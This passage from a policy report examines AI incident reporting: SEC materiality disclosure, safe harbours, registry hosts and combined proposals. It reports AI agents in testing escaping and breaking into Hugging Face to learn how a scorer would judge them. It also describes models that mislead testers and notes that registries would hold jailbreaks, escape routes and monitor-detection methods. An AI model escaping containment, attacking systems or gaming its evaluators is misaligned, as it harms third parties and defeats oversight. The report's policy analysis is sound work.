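| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents were meaningfully identifiable. Most of the general language did not closely match what had happened, since only 84 of the 278 passages had both the right type of technology and the right type of harm. For example, a company might warn that its chatbot could make mistakes without mentioning that the chatbot had recently misled someone.

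The seven cases mostly involved large costs or legal action. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges to close its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car business. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content were among the seven, nor were any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

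Severe incidents appeared slightly more often than limited ones (2 of 42 compared with 4 of 215), but these numbers are too small to show whether severity makes a difference. The main result is more reliable, because Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents they had classified as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. When they left out the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents still lacked a meaningful disclosure.

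The study doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Many of the incidents may have been unimportant to investors, and in 22 cases the company had only hosted the material or been mentioned in the database. Companies may also have disclosed incidents elsewhere, such as on their own websites. The sample leaves out failures the press never covered and 243 incidents at private companies.

Other developers may learn little from a reporting duty based on materiality. A company with billions of dollars in profit can suffer a revealing failure that has no noticeable effect on its accounts. An escape that harms nobody would seldom count as material, even if engineers elsewhere could learn a lot from it. When a company says nothing, outsiders also can't tell whether it judged the event unimportant or never considered it.

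A more specific rule can help. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows* describes a May 2026 filing by CB Financial Services, whose subsidiary bank had exposed customers' personal data through an unauthorised AI application. The company expected no material effect on its finances but considered the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data. That was a broad reading of the rule, and another bank might have decided differently. The deadline also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material.

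*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) says the Securities and Exchange Commission should define material AI incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or otherwise help many customers. A definition would make companies' decisions more consistent, but none of the examples covers a harmless escape from a test.

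Vague reporting rules can also let companies avoid disclosing problems. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that answered regulators' questions about defects with confusing language or denied that a problem concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for that same problem. Clearly worded rules can also leave gaps. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

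California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is open to similar arguments. A rule that lists observable events, as SAFE's draft does, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

### The argument over safe harbours

A company that reports an incident can still leave out most of the important details. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay between the agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days.

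Supporters of safe harbours think legal protection would make companies more candid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that companies and insurers worried about liability may turn to lawyers before safety engineers, then bury the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different.

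A broad safe harbour could protect negligent developers as well as honest ones. Suppose an engineer sees agents escaping in May, her manager lets the test continue, and the agents break into another company in July. To prove negligence, that company would want the May warning and the manager's reply. If the law protected everything the developer sent to an intermediary, the developer could keep those messages out of court by sending them to one.

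Legal protection for developers who report could also weaken their incentive to prevent harm. If reporting a break-in meant the victim could no longer sue, the developer would save money and the victim would bear the loss.

If a company would write a frank analysis only when courts cannot use it as evidence, protecting that analysis takes nothing from the victim. But companies often investigate because they need to fix the fault, and OpenAI published 37 pages on the Hugging Face intrusion without a safe harbour. Still, OpenAI's report might have said more about its managers' decisions if a court could not have used it.

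### Narrower kinds of protection

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes conditional safe harbours, under which a company can receive a smaller penalty, or none, if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The protection can exclude serious violations and bad faith. A regulator could offer it without taking away a victim's right to compensation, but a developer may fear the victim's lawsuit more than the fine.

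Another option, modelled on the hospitals' privilege, is to protect a developer's analysis but not the underlying facts. Similarly, under American law, courts may use the facts that NTSB investigators collect after an air accident, but not the board's conclusion about the probable cause.

This approach would be harder to apply to AI because the original evidence can be so large. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts to find four incidents. A victim who is entitled to the transcripts but not the analysis might never find the relevant ones. The law could therefore protect only the discussion of causes and mistakes, and leave unprotected a basic factual record, including the timeline, the affected systems, the relevant log files and when staff received warnings.

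Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a related approach to privacy, in which a report's level of detail depends on whether it is for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce the incident, or for a court. The public version would use categories broad enough that each contains several reports. But there are so few frontier developers that some categories might contain only one report.

Near misses have the best claim to strong protection, because nobody has suffered a loss that needs compensation. Wei and Heim find broad agreement in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. But if the same fault later hurts someone, the old report may prove that the company knew about the danger. If protection ended at that point, companies would hesitate to report the near misses most likely to happen again. Protecting the report but not the original warnings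 and their dates would still let the victim show what the company knew.

In the invented example, reporting the near miss left the developer $500,000 worse off. Suppose protection for the report alone removes $300,000 of the $400,000 legal cost, and confidentiality removes the $120,000 reputational cost. Reporting would still leave the developer $80,000 worse off, so the exchange would have to offer extra benefits worth more than that, perhaps by sending back a test that reveals the same fault in the developer's other systems. The federal cyber exchange often failed to provide that kind of help.

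## Who runs the registry, and proposals that combine the two designs

The value of a confidentiality promise depends on the body that makes it. A developer might show its logs to an agency with no power to punish, but refuse to show them to a prosecutor or to a board of its competitors. Existing registries differ widely in who controls them, how they are funded and who has access to their data.

### Who is in charge, who pays and who reads

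The table includes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

| Registry | In charge | Pays | Reads identifiable reports | Can demand more evidence | Checks that lessons are applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | NASA | The FAA | NASA's analysts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Patient safety organizations | Each organisation's owners | Member hospitals or a parent organisation | The organisation's staff | Nobody | Each hospital |
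| Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority | A board chosen by the governor and legislative leaders | A surcharge on health-care facilities | The Authority, and the health department for serious events | The health department | The health department, through inspections |
| CISA, once the CIRCIA rule applies | The agency's director | Congress | CISA's staff | CISA, by subpoena | Nobody |
| New York's DIGIT | The Department of Financial Services | Large AI developers | DIGIT and the bodies it shares with | The Attorney General, in an investigation | Nobody yet |
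| INPO | A board of nuclear executives | Member companies | INPO's staff | INPO's visiting teams | The next visiting team |

Whoever pays for a registry can weaken it. The FAA kept the budget for NASA's aviation incident registry flat for years, and the staff couldn't fully process most reports. Pennsylvania and New York reduce this risk by charging the organisations they oversee. A voluntary fee would work badly for frontier AI because there are so few developers that each could threaten to leave and withdraw a large part of the budget.

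The last column shows a common weakness. NASA received at least a dozen warnings about LaGuardia, but nobody had the job of checking what happened to them. Accident investigation has a low-cost partial remedy. The Transportation Department must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days and say whether it will act, and the NTSB publicly tracks the response. A law could require AI developers to answer a registry's recommendations in the same way, even if the registry could not fine them.

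### The store as a target

In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments and site protection plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. That month attackers also broke into a research network at MITRE, which holds the airlines' data for ASIAS. MITRE found no sign that they had reached its main network.

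An AI registry would hold working jailbreaks, escape routes and descriptions of how developers detect misbehaviour. AI agents might have reason to look for those descriptions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer would judge them, and a file explaining how monitors had caught earlier agents would have been more useful to them. The registry would also have to keep its records out of the text that companies use to train new models.

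Splitting the records between several bodies limits what one break-in can expose, but it gives attackers more places to try. Another option is to keep the central file short. The developer would store the full logs and send the registry a hash, a code calculated from the logs that changes if anyone edits them. An investigator could later use the hash to check that the logs were the originals. This works only if the developer is required to keep the logs, and the hash can't reveal anything the developer failed to log.

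### A regulator

A regulator can require a report, obtain the evidence behind it and order a fix. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that governments know much less than AI companies about the technology and its risks, and that mandatory reporting of serious incidents helps close this gap.

Australia chose this model after an OpenAI model broke into a government health-statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI sent its notice in September to a general email inbox that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A law requiring notice would not have made officials check the inbox more often, so any host also needs a contact point with staff who can recognise an urgent message.

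On 10 November the government announced a new regulator that would enforce rapid incident notification, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the announcement sets no start date and no threshold for which companies it covers. The announcement also doesn't mention "limited use" protection, which would restrict what officials could do with the information in a report.

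A government review released the same day recommends exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. It also recommends considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. Until Parliament legislates on these recommendations, companies' lawyers will probably advise them to say as little as possible.

The main argument against having a regulator host the registry is that companies will fear punishment for what they report, but regulators can also be too lenient. An FAA supervisor received an honest disclosure from Southwest about uninspected aircraft, yet let the airline keep flying them. A regulator that wants companies to keep disclosing problems may hesitate to take strong action, such as grounding a fleet.

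### A neutral public body

A neutral public body can collect reports of mistakes that people would not admit to an inspector, as NASA and Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority do. It has no product to sell and no reason to favour one developer over another. Unlike an industry body, it can take reports from victims and employees without the companies' permission.

Its weaknesses are that it can't make anyone act and that it depends on a government that may change its role. NIST, the usual candidate for AI, doesn't regulate AI companies, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. The other federal office that now takes voluntary reports belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency. A developer could reasonably want a law, not just a policy, specifying who else in government may read its report.

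On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a neutral international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want the registry to become public eventually. A public registry would help small developers and potential victims, but companies would write their reports knowing the public would eventually read them.

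### INPO and the power of insurance

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies believed another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

About every two years a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visits each plant and watches its operators work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the companies' chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting. INPO also analyses events at all the plants and sends them recommendations. The next visiting team checks whether the plant has followed them, which few of the other registries can do.

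Membership in INPO is voluntary, but a company would find it very hard to leave. Federal rules require a reactor's owner to carry about $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. The industry's own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance and, as a result, its licence.

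INPO works alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators must report certain events to the NRC, which normally publishes the reports. INPO keeps its own analyses confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse to give a public-interest group the safety reports that INPO had voluntarily shared with the agency.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of the harm this secrecy can do. INPO's teams criticised the plant for years, but its owner changed little and the public heard nothing. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure worked only after the shutdown, when it condemned the company's management in a letter to the board and the top executives soon left.

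AI developers would find INPO's model harder to copy. Most of INPO's founding members were local monopolies, so they could let another company's engineers inspect a control room without risking the loss of customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and an inspector from a rival would see unreleased models. There is also no law requiring AI developers to buy insurance. If there were, insurers could require membership of a reporting body, though they would first need enough incident data to price policies sensibly.

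### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned

In July 2026, a week before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

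Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted government involvement. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

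The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. It is unclear whether SAFA would receive the incident reports or only decide what they should contain. The planners also had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would run its own tests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about whether the government's testing centre has the money and expertise to do the job alone.

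The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign that they had launched it.

Comparing SAFA to FINRA overstates SAFA's authority. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined. It could expel a developer that hid an incident, but the developer could go on training models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," in an essay quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story.

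An industry body can hire people who understand the newest models, change its forms in weeks and ask for details that members would never send to a government. But a body run by three market leaders may write rules that suit them. People in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Meta, which would probably fall outside the first evaluations, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

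The antitrust risk is also greater than it was for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The newsletter suggests that the White House accord, under which signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, might in practice serve as permission to cooperate, but that would be a weak defence in court. A body that only set rules for incident reports would be much safer legally than one that also influenced when members released their models.

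### A voluntary hub at NIST

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants one central hub for AI incident reports, with voluntary reporting. In a memo for the group, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto asks Congress to create the hub at NIST. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could send reports. The hub would accept reports of harm that had already occurred and of hazards that might plausibly lead to an incident, on subjects ranging from biased tenant screening to chemical weapons.

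The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Reporters could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else, and the law would protect employees from retaliation. Robusto wants a statute because a legal guarantee of confidentiality is harder to withdraw. He thinks existing databases that lack such guarantees mostly collect incidents already in the news.

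Since October, developers have been able to send NIST voluntary reports of control incidents, but without the statutory protection that Robusto proposed. His memo also includes nothing like NASA's alerts, which reach someone who can fix a hazard while it still exists. NIST would study the reports and use them to classify incidents and write standards, which can take years. Robusto cites NIST's experience with the National Vulnerability Database as a qualification, but in 2024 NIST fell far behind in analysing that database's entries.

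### CSET's three channels

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief for Georgetown's CSET, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain "covered" incidents. Those organisations and other groups could voluntarily report anything outside that duty, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could also send reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes.

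CSET uses the word "federated" in an unusual way to describe this framework. There could be many registries, but one government authority would set minimum requirements for all of them, and agencies or private bodies would adapt these to their own fields. The shared requirements would help with the mismatched definitions that make today's databases hard to combine, while still letting a medical regulator ask about patients and a transport regulator ask about vehicles.

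The brief argues that each channel alone misses too much, and attributes missed incidents in health care to voluntary reporting. Later HHS evidence complicates that explanation, because hospitals in the 2018 sample also failed to file most of the reports that the law or CMS required. A better argument for three channels is that officials can check them against one another, for example by asking a developer why it didn't report an intrusion that a victim did.

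The brief leaves regulators to define a covered incident. That is a large omission, since California's experience shows that the definition can determine whether anyone has to report.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI starts from the laws that already exist and tries to repair them. Its September brief recommends:

1. extending mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. covering incidents that happen while a company trains or tests a model, or uses it in-house;
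3. having outsiders investigate any incident or near miss that is serious enough;
4. making it easier to trace an agent to its developer;
5. specifying which data developers must preserve;
6. trying out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
7. requiring plans to fix failures, checking that developers carry them out, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

Several of these match failures in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it, METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's invitation, and no law required OpenAI to share its lessons with Anthropic. The second item matters because a rule limited to products on the market would miss many of the worst cases. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that the law should mandate a regime because frontier AI is as critical to security as nuclear power and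 aviation. But its proposal covers AI only after deployment, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

Reports would presumably keep going to the state offices and the EU's AI Office, so GovAI's plan would improve the reports each office receives without creating a single hub. The seventh item would fill the empty last column of the table. The first and sixth items need careful timing, because if the duty to report near misses took effect years before the safe harbour, companies would learn to write short, defensive reports and might keep doing so after it arrived.

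### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that laws like New York's RAISE Act cover too few AI systems. The act covers models based on the resources used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on how much it can do alone, which tools it has and where it is used. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

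Suppose a freight company downloads an open model and builds an agent to book deliveries. The agent guesses a supplier's password and changes the supplier's orders. The model's developer never sees this because the model runs on the freight company's computers. New York's law doesn't require the freight company to report it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that build, supply and deploy a system.

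They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this problem. METR encountered a version of it when it used one of OpenAI's models to analyse the attack. A reporting standard should therefore require reports to list the AI systems that helped with an investigation, in case one is later found to have been unreliable.

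A reporting duty that covered every user of AI agents would be enormous. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects that Amodei's broader plan imposes fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. The same objection would apply to this duty if each report needed a lawyer. Matias and Zhang recommend strong rules on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. Sector bodies like the patient safety organizations could do much of this work, since a small hospital or bank already knows whom to contact.

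| Proposal | Compulsory reports | Where they go | What developers get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robusto | None | A hub at NIST | Standards, guidance and a classification of incidents |
| Dixon and Frase | Covered incidents, which regulators would define | Independent bodies under one rulebook | An investigation agency's findings and comparable data |
| GovAI | Serious incidents and near misses, including internal ones | The existing authorities | Shared lessons and checks on repairs |
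| Matias and Zhang | Open, but duties should follow an agent's autonomy, tools and setting | New York's system, with reports from the whole supply chain | Common standards for reports and later analyses |

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines the designs in another way. According to a LessWrong post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, developers would have to report incidents from the day they trained a model past a computing threshold. The largest developers, roughly five of them, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. This assessor could notice near misses that the company had overlooked, but if the company chose and paid it, it would have a reason to be less thorough.

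### Whether one body can both learn and punish

According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office called DIGIT within New York's Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act and enforces some of its provisions. DIGIT may also pass incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue. Matias and Zhang think the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

How much this matters depends on what a company would have to admit. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to stop any test in which an agent escapes. An agent escapes, and a manager who knows the rule lets the test run until morning. The developer can report the escape and its date without much legal risk. Reporting the manager's decision is far riskier, because California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. A lawyer would cut that decision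 from the report, even though other developers would learn the most from it.

Pilots' distrust of the FAA and hospitals' distrust of CMS suggest that the fear of reporting to a regulator is real. But European aviation regulators receive many reports under a law that restricts how they may use them, and American airlines disclose violations directly to the FAA in return for leniency. Limits on what officials may do with a report may therefore matter more than whether a regulator receives it.

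None of this measures candour directly. GovAI's pilot could help if its organisers compared reports made with and without protection and counted how many in each group explained the cause. Until then, the most useful precedent is the nuclear industry, where operators send factual notices to the regulator and franker analysis to INPO. For AI, the body receiving the analysis could be public, so that competitors did not control it, and the regulator would keep the right to investigate using the original logs.

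The body that received the analyses would still need a narrow duty to warn the regulator of imminent danger. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. Without a similar exception to confidentiality, an analyst who learned in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet might have had to keep that secret until the agents broke into Hugging Face.
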